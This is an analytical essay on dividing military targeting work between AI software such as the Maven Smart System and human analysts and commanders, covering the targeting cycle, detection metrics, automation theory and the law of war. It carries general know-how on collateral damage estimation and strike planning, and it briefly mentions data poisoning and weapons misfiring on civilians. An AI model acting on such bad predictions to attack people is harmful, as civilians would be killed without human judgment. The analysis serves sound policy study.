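# Which military targeting tasks AI does better than people, and which need human judgment

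## How military targeting works and where software enters it

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, in what order and by what means, then checking what the attack did. For most of the last century, armies did this with photographs, maps and large staffs. Since 2017, the United States has added software that searches imagery for objects and, more recently, language models that summarise reports and suggest plans. Many officers think machines should do the searching and people should make the judgments. The evidence supports this view for some targeting tasks but not others.

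The standard American description of targeting is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual for all the armed services. *Joint Publication 3-60* defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a commander is considering for attack or some other action. The targeting cycle runs from finding a possible target, through identifying, approving and attacking it, to assessing the result. The manual divides the cycle into six phases, which overlap in practice: the commander's objectives, target development, capabilities analysis, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and combat assessment. The Army teaches a shorter version: decide, detect, deliver, assess. In both versions, a commander first sets out the operation's purpose and which kinds of target matter to it, before anyone looks at images.

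### One vehicle park, from image to assessment

Suppose a commander wants to slow the enemy's supplies to a front, and a satellite photographs forty trucks in a walled yard at the edge of a town.

Collection managers and intelligence analysts choose which places to watch, based on planners' questions. Software then gathers the data from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals and puts it on one map.

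The next step is detection, which means marking where a type of object, such as a vehicle, appears in an image. Analysts used to do this by eye. Now a computer-vision model draws a labeled box around each truck and counts the trucks, and an analyst confirms or rejects each label.

Forty trucks may belong to an army, a grocery wholesaler or a relief agency, and from above they look much alike. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* distinguishes a target's physical characteristics, which describe what it is and can be detected by sensors, from its functional characteristics, which describe what it does and "most often cannot be directly observed". Analysts have to infer function from other evidence, such as radio traffic, an informant's report, or the trucks' route and departure time. Before an attack, they must reach positive identification, which means reasonable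 certainty that an object or person is a lawful target. Software helps by putting the sources side by side and searching old detections for patterns. It may show that the trucks drive towards the front every third night, but analysts would still have to infer that they carry shells.

The intelligence agencies can vet the yard if the commander sees a high risk of mistaking what it is for, or thinks that civilians and soldiers may both use it. Their answers do not bind the commander. The Joint Chiefs make vetting optional and advise against vetting every target, because that would strain the agencies and draw effort away from the risky cases. Close human scrutiny was therefore already scarce before software began to propose targets faster.

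Target validation checks that a proposed target still matches its records and that law and orders permit an attack on it. A board of staff officers usually does this with advice from a military lawyer. They check whether the yard fits the commander's guidance, whether the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force) permit an attack, and whether the yard is on the no-strike list of hospitals, schools, religious sites and other protected places. An outdated record is dangerous at this step. If the army left in spring and a bus company moved in, a new image would still show a yard full of large vehicles. The software does mostly clerical work, storing the electronic folder on each target and keeping the lists.

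Next the staff estimate whom else the attack would hurt. Trained and certified people normally do this using a fixed method called collateral damage estimation. Slides from a 2017 talk on military law, published by the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War (ISMLLW, 2018), describe five levels of the method. The first four use distances that shrink from 500 metres to 20, and the fifth estimates casualties. One sample record, from a scenario set around Tripoli, covers an attack on a headquarters with a Mk-82 bomb. It lists "D:250, N:12", apparently 250 expected casualties by day and 12 by night, and the instruction "Night time attack only". Attacking at night instead of by day cuts the estimate by about 95 percent. A computer can draw circles at the set distances, count the buildings inside them and compare the day and night estimates, but the commander decides whether 12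 casualties are acceptable for an attack on that headquarters.

To choose the weapon, specialists called weaponeers calculate how many munitions of which kind would produce the effect the commander wants, and a certified analyst measures the exact position of the aim point in three dimensions. Software can now rank the aircraft or other weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel.

The joint force commander, who leads all the services in the operation, approves a list of targets ranked by priority or delegates the approval. The draft list often holds more targets than the available forces can attack, so the staff mark a cut line. The unit that receives the order plans its own mission, and software can write and send the formatted messages. Afterwards, analysts view the damage on the same screens that showed the trucks, and assess whether the yard still works as a supply point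 and whether to strike again.

Staff do not always have time for all this. The Joint Chiefs call targeting deliberate when staff can plan ahead, and dynamic when a target is identified too late to be included in the plan, usually within the current 24 hours. The same general standards of care apply to both, but staff may have less information about a dynamic target by the point of attack.

In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the retired Army targeting officer Jesse Crifasi matches kinds of AI to these steps. He assigns pattern recognition to detection, optimisation to the pairing of weapons with targets, and clustering models to damage assessment. He wants software to assist but not replace the people who check the rules of engagement, weigh civilian harm or judge military necessity. His argument is partly legal. Commanders are accountable for these choices, so they need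 tools whose output can be explained, and he rejects some methods as black boxes for that reason. Yet he recommends deep learning for detection, although deep networks are also hard to explain. His division is an experienced officer's judgment, and he did not test people against software on any of the tasks.

### Why imagery outgrew its analysts

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than trained analysts could watch, and some of the footage went unreviewed. In 2022, the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from its satellites alone, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. If those are calendar years, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts working around the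 clock. Maxar has since launched more satellites, and the Pentagon collects far more imagery than Maxar does.

The estimate is rough, and it came from a firm that sells imagery. It is also based on the assumption that someone should look at everything, while an analyst with a good lead looks at only one yard. But analysts have no lead when they search for vehicle parks that nobody yet knows about, so often either software checks those images or no one does.

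### Maven and the Maven Smart System

Maven is the US military programme, begun in 2017, that builds software to detect objects in imagery. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over as the main contractor and built the Maven Smart System. This platform shows Maven's detections alongside other intelligence and links them to weapons. People often call both the programme and the platform Maven, which causes confusion because the detection models are only one of the platform's many feeds.

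The platform is an AI decision support system, which is software that gathers data, marks or ranks possible targets, and suggests actions for a person to accept or reject. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) puts Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender in the same class. It lists six functions for such a system: taking in data of all kinds, producing information suited to each user's role, letting users build their own displays, automating steps that follow a decision, sharing one body of knowledge among many people, and connecting to older systems so that nobody has to retype anything.

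A user of the Maven Smart System works from a map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson, cited by CSIS. When a computer-vision model finds a possible target in satellite or drone imagery, a yellow box appears around it. The user can confirm the label, select the target, compare a ranked list of weapons that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result, all without leaving the program. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

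Much of the gain seems to come from bringing data together. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Maven, recalled that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. One Army corps reported that about 20 people did the targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in 2003. CSIS concludes that the platform can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its figures cover staffing and speed, not how often targeting cells made mistakes before and after adopting the platform.

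Still, the platform has spread quickly. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quoted a Pentagon official who said it had over 100,000 users in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January, before the war in Iran. Adamowski (2026), in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, reported on 30 November that Poland had bought it too.

The newer functions rely on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Palantir's documents describe one tool that works on files a user uploads, another that gives assistants access to the organisation's own information, and a third that lets staff build small applications without writing code. A former technology chief for Maven told Manson that the models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action, which are plans that state which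 forces do what, when and how. Crifasi doubts that an off-the-shelf model is ready for this. In Army usage, an order to "destroy" a target means making it unable to do its main job for the rest of the mission, and a general-purpose model may miss that.

Until 2026 the platform's language model was Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use it for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk and began to remove its models. In September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that all the Maven Smart System work had moved to other models "months ago". He said that Maven users had newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT, which they liked better, and xAI's Grok, which they found faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October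 Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, also named Google's models and open-weight ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron among the department's models, said that the people who build an application choose its model, and denied that AI picks the targets (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

No single language model's error rate can therefore represent the platform's. Each model "fails in its own characteristic way", to adapt a remark in Scientific American, and users have to learn the new model's failings after a switch. The yellow boxes are a different matter because separate computer-vision models produce them.

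### How to score a search

Sankar's denial fits how the screen works, because a person does select the target. But the person selects from what the software has marked, and three measures show how much that matters. Recall is the share of the objects present that a searcher finds. Precision is the share of a searcher's detections that are correct. Prevalence is the share of places searched that contain the object.

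Take some invented numbers. A region contains a million places, and 100 of them hold a vehicle park, so the prevalence is one in 10,000. A detector has a recall of 90 percent and wrongly marks one in every thousand of the other places. It will mark 90 real parks and about 1,000 false ones, which makes its precision roughly 8 percent. Move the same detector to a region where 10,000 of the million places hold a park, and it marks 9,000 real ones and 990 false ones. Its precision is now 90 percent, although nothing in the software has changed. In general:

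precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

A precision figure therefore means little unless prevalence is similar in the test and in the war. In the first region, an analyst can check all 1,090 marks and throw out the false ones, but could not realistically check a million places. The detector did not mark the ten parks it missed, so an analyst who looks only at the marks will never see them. Human confirmation can raise precision but not recall.

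These scores also depend on what counts as correct. If the task is to find trucks, a box around the grocery wholesaler's trucks is a correct detection. Even perfect recall and precision would therefore not establish that any box contained a lawful target.

### Three questions to keep apart

Claims that AI is better or worse than people at some part of targeting usually answer one of three questions, but readers often take them as answers to all three.

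One question is whether a machine can get through more material than any staff could. The 85-year estimate is relevant only to this question. A detector that performs worse than a trained analyst on every image may still be worth having if the analyst would never have opened most of them.

Another question is about accuracy per item, meaning whether the machine or the person is right more often when given the same image or file and enough time. Only a test that gives both the same task can answer it, and the result for spotting trucks may not hold for working out whose trucks they are.

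The last question is who must decide, however accurate the software is. Software might predict the casualties from a strike on the truck yard better than any officer, but the law might still require a commander to judge whether the attack is worth those casualties.

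## Theories of how to divide work between people and machines

Engineers were dividing work between people and machines long before militaries used AI for targeting. The best-known scheme comes from air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Frick and colleagues (1951) tried to predict which jobs controllers would keep as their equipment improved. The ten psychologists made eleven comparisons between people and machines, which engineers now call the Fitts list.

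### The Fitts list

| People did better at | Machines of 1951 did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
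| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Some entries in the list by Fitts and colleagues rested on experiments. Pilots using their instruments, for example, took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin levelling an aircraft, much longer than an autopilot would need. Fitts and colleagues admitted that other entries were "little better than informed opinions". They used "judgment" to mean drawing on experience, as when a controller in an unfamiliar emergency recalls similar ones and works out what to do.

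Fitts and his colleagues limited their list to "present-day machines" and wrote that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. Taken literally today, the list would have people search photographs for trucks, because it assigns pattern recognition to people. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, De Winter and Dodou (2011) conceded that machine learning had brought inductive reasoning to computers and that software could beat people at recognising faces under some conditions. They still defended the list as a rough theory that engineers automate whatever a machine does better.

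Fitts came to doubt his own list of what people and machines each do better, and in 1962 he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". He noted that if psychologists could explain exactly how a person does a task, engineers could presumably build a machine to do it as well or better. The tasks listed as human strengths were therefore partly those nobody had yet explained. Machine learning has since removed the need for an explanation, because engineers can train a detector on labelled pictures without knowing how analysts recognise a truck.

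Fitts and his colleagues also warned in 1951 that people are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, because they grow bored and sometimes fall asleep. They called such monitoring "one of the worst kinds of work situations" for keeping someone alert, and recommended that machines check people instead. People quote this warning less often than the list.

### A separate level for each stage

Targeting uses several of these abilities in turn, so a single verdict on whether people or machines do it better is of little use. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. A designer can then choose a different level of automation for each stage.

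A ten-point scale describes how people and computers can divide decisions and actions. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6 it carries out the option unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

Designers choosing a level of automation first consider how it would affect the people involved. It might lighten their work, but it might also make them less aware of events, too trusting of the software and less skilled over time. Designers then consider how reliable the software is and how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. The three researchers were more willing to automate the first two stages heavily than to hand over decisions in dangerous work.

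The Maven Smart System roughly fits this pattern: it heavily automates the first two stages, and a person chooses the strike. A designer could raise the level of automation at one stage without changing the others.

A higher level of automation helps more when it is correct and does more harm when it fails. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares this to felling trees: "The higher the tree, the harder it falls." Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex systems, agree with a fellow researcher, David Kaber, that models dividing work into stages may not match what those operators do. An army that used such a model to choose its levels of automation would still have to observe a targeting cell at work.

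### Why cheap prediction might make judgment more valuable

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) draws on economics to divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means using available information to fill in missing information, so it covers the present as well as the future. A detector that labels a truck in an image is predicting, because it uses the pixels to infer what the object is.

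Judgment means deciding what matters and how much, which the economists call specifying the payoffs. This differs from judgment in the Fitts list. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, a controller who recalls ten similar emergencies is mostly predicting. He uses judgment when he decides how much delay to accept for a safer landing.

They argue that machine learning makes predictions less expensive to produce, which raises demand for whatever is used with them, as cheaper bread raises demand for butter. Data and judgment therefore become more valuable, because predictions are made from data and people need judgment to decide how to use them. An army that finds a thousand possible targets a day instead of a hundred has ten times as many decisions to make about whether to attack.

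People can sometimes make the judgment in advance. If a commander can state exactly which action should follow from each prediction, software can apply that judgment to thousands of cases. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's medical example, some diagnoses lead directly to a treatment, so a developer could program the link. But diabetes and depression need different treatment in different patients, so a doctor has to judge each case.

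One theory sorts military tasks by how much good data there is and how hard the judgment is. Logistics and administration have plentiful data and clear goals, so they suit automation. Intelligence and planning have plentiful data but hard judgments, so people should work with software and check it closely. Strategy and command have little data and hard judgments, which favours people. The dangerous combination is a clear goal with poor data, because a machine will act on bad predictions to reach the goal. For example, a weapon might fire on civilians or friendly troops by mistake.

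Lindsay (2023) argued in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that AI succeeds in business partly because business offers stable rules and many chances to learn. Georgia Tech, where Lindsay now works, gave the example of the mining company Rio Tinto, whose self-driving trucks follow well-mapped routes. War offers fewer stable rules and fewer chances to learn, and an enemy tries to take them away. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect enemies to use new tactics, poison the data, and present targets that are morally harder to attack.

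*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) extended the argument and concluded that AI would make people more important in war. But *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), which modelled judgment as thought that takes effort, found that prediction and judgment raise each other's value only while judgment is not too difficult. A commander who cannot work out the payoffs may take a safe default however good the forecast is. Judgment could also become more valuable without more people being needed to exercise it. The Army corps that reported needing far fewer targeting staff may have saved only clerical work, but the reduction could also have left less time for each decision.

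Goldfarb and Lindsay also did not measure how well people and software performed any of these tasks. "Targeting" is too broad to fit in one place in their scheme, since an army may have millions of pictures of trucks but very few reliable records of what the trucks carried.

### A truck parked beside a house

Suppose a drone films a truck beside a house. An informant says the truck carried shells last night. There is washing on a line behind the house.

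Under the stage model, designers could heavily automate acquisition and analysis if the software proved reliable. It could steer the camera, label the truck, match it to earlier sightings and estimate how many people are indoors. It could also rank the options of striking now, waiting until the truck drives away, and continuing to watch. Because a mistake might kill a family, designers following the model would probably let the software only suggest an option and require a person to approve it.

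Goldfarb and Lindsay would classify the film as data, and the detector's label, the truck's cargo and the number of people indoors as predictions. These predictions are not equally reliable, because the detector has learned from many trucks but almost nothing in its training bears on what this one is carrying. The judgment is how much it is worth to destroy the shells and how bad it would be to kill the people in the house.

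Some invented numbers separate the prediction from the judgment. Let p be the probability that the truck carries shells. A commander values a strike at +10 if it does, after allowing for the danger to the house, and at −100 if it does not. The expected value is:

10p − 100(1 − p)

If p is 0.8, the result is −12 and the commander should hold fire. Another commander, who counts the mistake as −20, gets +4 from the same prediction and strikes. The first commander would need p to exceed about 0.91 to strike. Better software might make predictions that certain, but it could not show which commander had the right payoffs. The law also restricts these choices, so a positive expected value does not make a strike lawful.

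The stage model and Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory disagree about how much of a decision software makes when it ranks the options. In the stage model, software that puts "strike now" first has taken over part of the decision, and designers could let it take over more as it became more reliable. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory, software can rank options only after someone has chosen the payoffs, or how much each outcome is worth, and more reliable predictions would not replace that choice. The person who made it may be a programmer who worked on the software a year earlier and had never heard of the town where the strike would take place.

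A fully automatic strike is level 10 on the ten-point scale, with nobody involved in the decision, but on Goldfarb and Lindsay's account it could be one commander's judgment applied to many trucks. A rule that required "human judgment" without saying when a person must exercise it might therefore allow the strike if judged by their account and forbid it if judged by the scale.

### What automation does to the people who remain

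Any division of work depends on people staying good at their share of it. Under the stage model, designers should watch for fading skills. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) had already argued that the usual way of automating makes this problem likely. She looked at factories and power plants where computers ran the process and operators stepped in when something went wrong. Designers had automated what they knew how to automate and left operators the rest, including the hardest cases. Operators no longer had the easy cases they used to practise on.

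People lose skills they don't use. Bainbridge noted that some automated plants seemed to work well because their operators had once run them by hand, and later generations would not have that experience. Operators also need to know what has happened recently. Some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time to do this. In targeting, an analyst who has spent a year confirming the software's yellow boxes may have to judge one strange vehicle in a few minutes, without having watched the street that morning.

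Companies install a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than a person, then ask a person to make sure that the decisions are right. Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" calls this "an impossible task", because if the computer weighs more factors than the person can follow, the person can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

That objection is strong for some targeting tasks and weak for others. If software draws a box on an image, an analyst can see whether the box contains a truck, even if she could never have searched the whole region. She cannot as easily check the software's claim that the truck belongs to an army supply unit if the claim is based on months of movements and thousands of messages. Bainbridge's remedies included regular practice by hand or on a simulator. She thought the operators of the most successful automation might need the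 most training, because they would so rarely have to step in.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, rejected the question of who does what. Their title mocks the Fitts list's nickname, short for "men are better at, machines are better at". They argued that giving part of a job to a machine changes how people work, and that people develop new habits, strengths and weaknesses. They wanted designers to ask instead how people and automation could work together.

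An analyst who watches one vehicle park for a month learns its routine, including when the baker's van arrives. If software finds 300 vehicle parks for her, she may spend the month checking its detections instead. She would still be "the human who identifies the target", but she would no longer have the knowledge that made her good at it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further and argues that, by comparing workers with machines, engineers learned to reshape the workers to perform more like machines. A manager who graded the analyst on detections checked per hour would be reshaping her in this way.

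De Winter and Dodou replied that theories of teamwork are hard to test and do not tell an engineer whether to automate a particular function. The objection is fair, since a contractor has to decide what to build. But Dekker and Woods have shown why testing the analyst and the detector separately cannot determine which functions to automate. An army would have to test them together, on the queue as it arrives in operations.

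The strategist James Johnson makes a related objection in an essay for CSIS. He accepts that an army could try to keep machine prediction separate from human judgment through training and exercises, but he expects tired and hurried people to fail to do so in practice. A commander who always takes the first option on a ranked list would, in effect, be using the software's payoffs. Johnson also argues that AI cannot reliably support command decisions, but that broader claim rests mostly on theory about the chaos of war.

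### Human judgments inside the detector

Even detection depends on choices people made earlier, including which labels the detector uses. If the labels include "military truck" and "civilian truck", the people who label the training pictures must decide which applies to an army lorry delivering bread, or to a farmer's pickup with a gun mounted on it. The detector then applies their decision across a whole region. If the only label is "truck", an analyst has to make the distinction later.

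Someone also chooses how confident the detector must be before a box appears. Suppose that its score is an accurate probability, that a false box costs F and that a missed truck costs M. Showing a box is worthwhile when:

score > F ÷ (F + M)

The threshold is 0.1 if missing a truck is nine times as bad as a false detection, and about 0.67 if a false detection is twice as bad as a miss. A vehicle with a score of 0.3 would appear on screen at a headquarters using the first threshold but not at one using the second, even if both had the same image and model.

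A false box wastes a minute of an analyst's time if she checks it properly, but it could lead to deaths if the people after her treat every box as a target. If engineers set a low threshold because they expect careful checking, that threshold is a poor choice for a unit that has no time to check.

Users make such choices too. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a Palantir product that, according to the company, sends an alert when the data satisfy a rule the user has written. An officer might ask for an alert whenever three trucks stop near one house. He would be deciding in advance what deserves attention, and might overlook anything his rule doesn't cover.

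These are judgments made in advance, in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, though often nobody records them as such. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) considers whether human judgment during development and testing could be enough. It accepts that people need not decide at every step, but argues that judgment can be too far removed from an outcome to serve its purposes, such as safety and making someone responsible. For example, an engineer who set a threshold of 0.1 for trucks in an empty desert did not consider a house with washing behind it.

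### Drawing the line by task and conditions

These objections seriously weaken any permanent list of what people and machines do better. They are weaker against a narrow claim, such as that a given detector finds more trucks than analysts do in summer images of open country when each analyst has ten seconds per image. Wood and colleagues argue that criticisms of one military system often do not apply to another, and that people should therefore discuss particular systems and uses instead of "AI". They also think context usually matters more than the system itself in deciding whether a use is permissible.

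A dividing line of this kind can move in either direction. Machines may take on more of the work when a better model arrives, and people may take some back when snow falls, the enemy paints its trucks white, or the army moves to a city where many of the trucks are old military ones. People can take the work back only if they have kept up the skill, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

Machines do much more of the work now than in Fitts's time. Software first took over much of pattern recognition, and in some experiments it has planned better than officers, which is hard to reconcile with any rule that reserves planning for people. Machines therefore seem increasingly able to exercise judgment in the 1951 sense of using past experience.

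Choosing the payoffs is harder to hand over to a machine. In 2022 Lindsay asked, in Georgia Tech's account of his work, when people would automate judgment and whether parts of it would be hard to automate. Engineers could train a model on commanders' past decisions to predict what they would do about the truck. That would turn much of the judgment into prediction, but someone would still have to decide which commanders to copy and whether they had been right.

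*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) draws a firmer boundary, arguing that AI systems cannot have the insight that some moral decisions require. A system might correctly identify an enemy combatant whom the law allows soldiers to attack, yet miss a moral reason to spare him. Some soldiers, for example, have refused to shoot an enemy they caught bathing, a case philosophers call the "naked soldier". The claim seems too strong if it means that AI cannot notice such reasons, because language models can readily list reasons to hold fire. It is harder to test whether a system gives those reasons the right weight. Engineers can check a predicted number of people in a house against the number who were there, but they have no such record for checking a judgment of how bad it would be to kill those people.

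## What law and ethics require a person to decide

The law of war also combines questions that an investigator could answer afterwards with questions that no record could settle. The main text on attacks is the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), or Additional Protocol I, a treaty for wars between states. The United States and Turkey have not joined it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, notes in its casebook that customary law has parallel rules. These rules arise from what states generally do and accept as binding, and they also cover civil wars. Governments disagree about how closely the two sets of rules match.

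### Three duties and the questions inside them

Distinction is the legal duty to attack only combatants, military objectives, and civilians while they are taking a direct part in the fighting. Article 48 sets out the basic rule, and Articles 51 and 52 give the details. To count as a military objective, an object must contribute effectively to military action by its "nature, location, purpose or use", and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank is military by nature, but a yard of supply trucks is military only by use, so it stops being a lawful target if a bus company takes it over. When attackers doubt whether a house or school is serving the enemy, they must presume that it is not.

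Proportionality is the legal ban on attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. Article 51 sets no maximum number of civilian deaths and no fixed ratio of deaths to military advantage.

Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to verify targets and reduce civilian harm. Under Article 57, planners must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is lawful. "Feasible" usually means practicable at the time, given military needs. Planners must also choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. They must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must also warn civilians unless circumstances prevent it.

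| Duty | Factual questions | Evaluative questions |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | What is in the yard, who uses it, and what did this man do today? | How much doubt is acceptable before attacking? |
| Proportionality | How many civilians would the attack kill, and what would it achieve? | Would those deaths be excessive? |
| Precautions | Is the record current? Which weapon or hour would kill fewest? | How much delay or danger to one's own troops is worth accepting? |

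Some questions are hard to assign wholly to software or to people. Software might establish that a civilian drove a truck of ammunition, but a lawyer has to decide whether the driver was taking a direct part in the fighting. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, taking shells to a front line counts, but taking them from a factory to a port does not. Software could apply that rule once it had the route.

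### Eight people in a courtyard

Suppose an enemy headquarters occupies a house, and a drone films eight civilians in the courtyard next door. Counting them is a factual task. So is estimating that each has a 75 percent chance of still being there when the bomb lands, and that the bomb would kill half of those present. With these invented numbers, the expected deaths are:

8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 3

Software might do every step of this better than an officer. Investigators could check the count against the number of people who were there, and the percentages against the results of many strikes.

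Suppose a smaller bomb would kill only a fifth of those present, reducing the expected deaths to 1.2. If it is just as likely to destroy the headquarters and the unit has one available, the duty to minimise harm requires the unit to use it, and a computer could make the comparison. But if the large bomb has a 90 percent chance of destroying the headquarters and the small one has 60 percent, someone must decide whether the extra 30 percentage points justify 1.8 more expected deaths.

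The staff must also ask whether three deaths would be excessive. They might predict that losing the headquarters would delay an enemy assault by two days. That prediction is also about a matter of fact, though it is much harder to check than the number of people in a courtyard. But deciding how many civilian lives a two-day delay is worth is a choice of payoffs, like the one the two commanders disagreed on in the case of the truck beside a house.

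The same average can also describe very different risks. Three expected deaths could mean three people who will almost certainly die, or a one-in-ten chance of killing a wedding party of thirty. The protocol does not specify whether to treat these alike, so the commander has to choose.

An army could program a limit, such as three expected deaths for a strike on a headquarters, and software would apply it more evenly than tired officers. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, the limit would be a judgment made in advance. It would be the same for a headquarters directing an assault and for one whose staff were packing to leave, unless the people who set it had anticipated the difference.

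### The reasonable commander

Courts expect a commander to decide reasonably, not to find the single correct answer. In 2003 an international tribunal tried Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. The judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Three years earlier, a committee reviewing NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the same tribunal's prosecutor had written of the "reasonable military commander". The committee expected commanders with different backgrounds and combat experience to disagree in close cases.

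The standard excludes hindsight. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of one charge, laying waste to the Norwegian province of Finnmark. He had feared a Soviet pursuit that never came. The judges thought he might have been wrong but could honestly have judged the destruction necessary, given the facts as they appeared to him.

Software makes it harder to say what a commander knew. Suppose the screen shows three expected deaths, but engineers tested the model only on daytime footage and the strike is at night. A reasonable commander would presumably ask about the testing before relying on the number. Now suppose the software searched a database containing a photograph of children in the courtyard but did not display it. The law has not yet settled whether that information was available to the commander. A prosecutor could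 argue that it was, despite the commander's objection that nobody could have read the whole database.

Lawyers also disagree about how much the standard allows judgments to differ, and experiments have tested how consistently experts apply proportionality. Disagreement among experts would not show that software should decide.

### Whether the decider must be human

None of the four articles explicitly requires a person to make each decision. Article 57 is addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the diplomats who drafted it in the 1970s surely had people in mind. Some lawyers conclude that only a person can carry out these duties, because a machine has no legal duties and cannot act reasonably or in good faith. Others reply that the duties concern the result and the care taken. On their reading, a commander with good grounds to trust a system can meet the duties by using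 it, just as a commander can rely on a missile's homing device.

States in the UN talks have not agreed that existing law requires a person to select each target. The reading that requires a person to decide fits proportionality better, because the treaty gives no test for "excessive" that a programmer could copy. For verification, the reading that lets a program decide is more persuasive. If a program can tell more reliably than an officer whether a yard has changed hands, it would be odd to read the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target as a reason not to use it.

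The Pentagon takes a version of the second reading. According to its law of war manual, the rules on attacks bind people, not weapons, so a weapon need not itself make legal determinations. Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon kept that phrase when it revised the directive in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

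The directive does not ban such weapons or require an operator to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most of them before formal development and again before the forces receive them. Exemptions include supervised defences against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government explained that the "appropriate" level of human judgment varies with the weapon, the setting and the function, and that it does not require manual control. A commander might therefore exercise that judgment by choosing a stretch of road, an hour and a type of vehicle, then releasing a weapon that picks out the vehicles itself.

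That flexibility suits systems as different as a ship's missile defence and a drone over a town, but it makes the phrase a weak test, because "appropriate" does not specify how much judgment is enough. The directive covers weapon systems, so it does not set a level of judgment for software that only proposes targets to an officer.

### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The ICRC is less strict about decision support systems than about autonomous weapons. It does not ask states to ban them, and it accepts that they could help a commander by showing where civilians are. But it wants people to make the legal assessments, with enough time and information to question what the software proposes. A 2024 essay by Zhou and Greipl on the ICRC's law blog sums up this view in its subtitle, *Supporting Humans, Not Replacing Them*. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang warned in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*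 (2024) that the word "support" can mislead, because it implies that the software strengthens the person's role when it may weaken it. They also thought that the long debate over autonomous weapons had drawn attention away from uses of AI that may matter more.

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or whose target profile represents people. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to carrying passengers. A weapon that matches the bus to a stored profile could hit it after it had regained its protection. The proposal would bar an autonomous weapon from attacking the truck yard,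 but an officer using the Maven Smart System could still order a strike on it.

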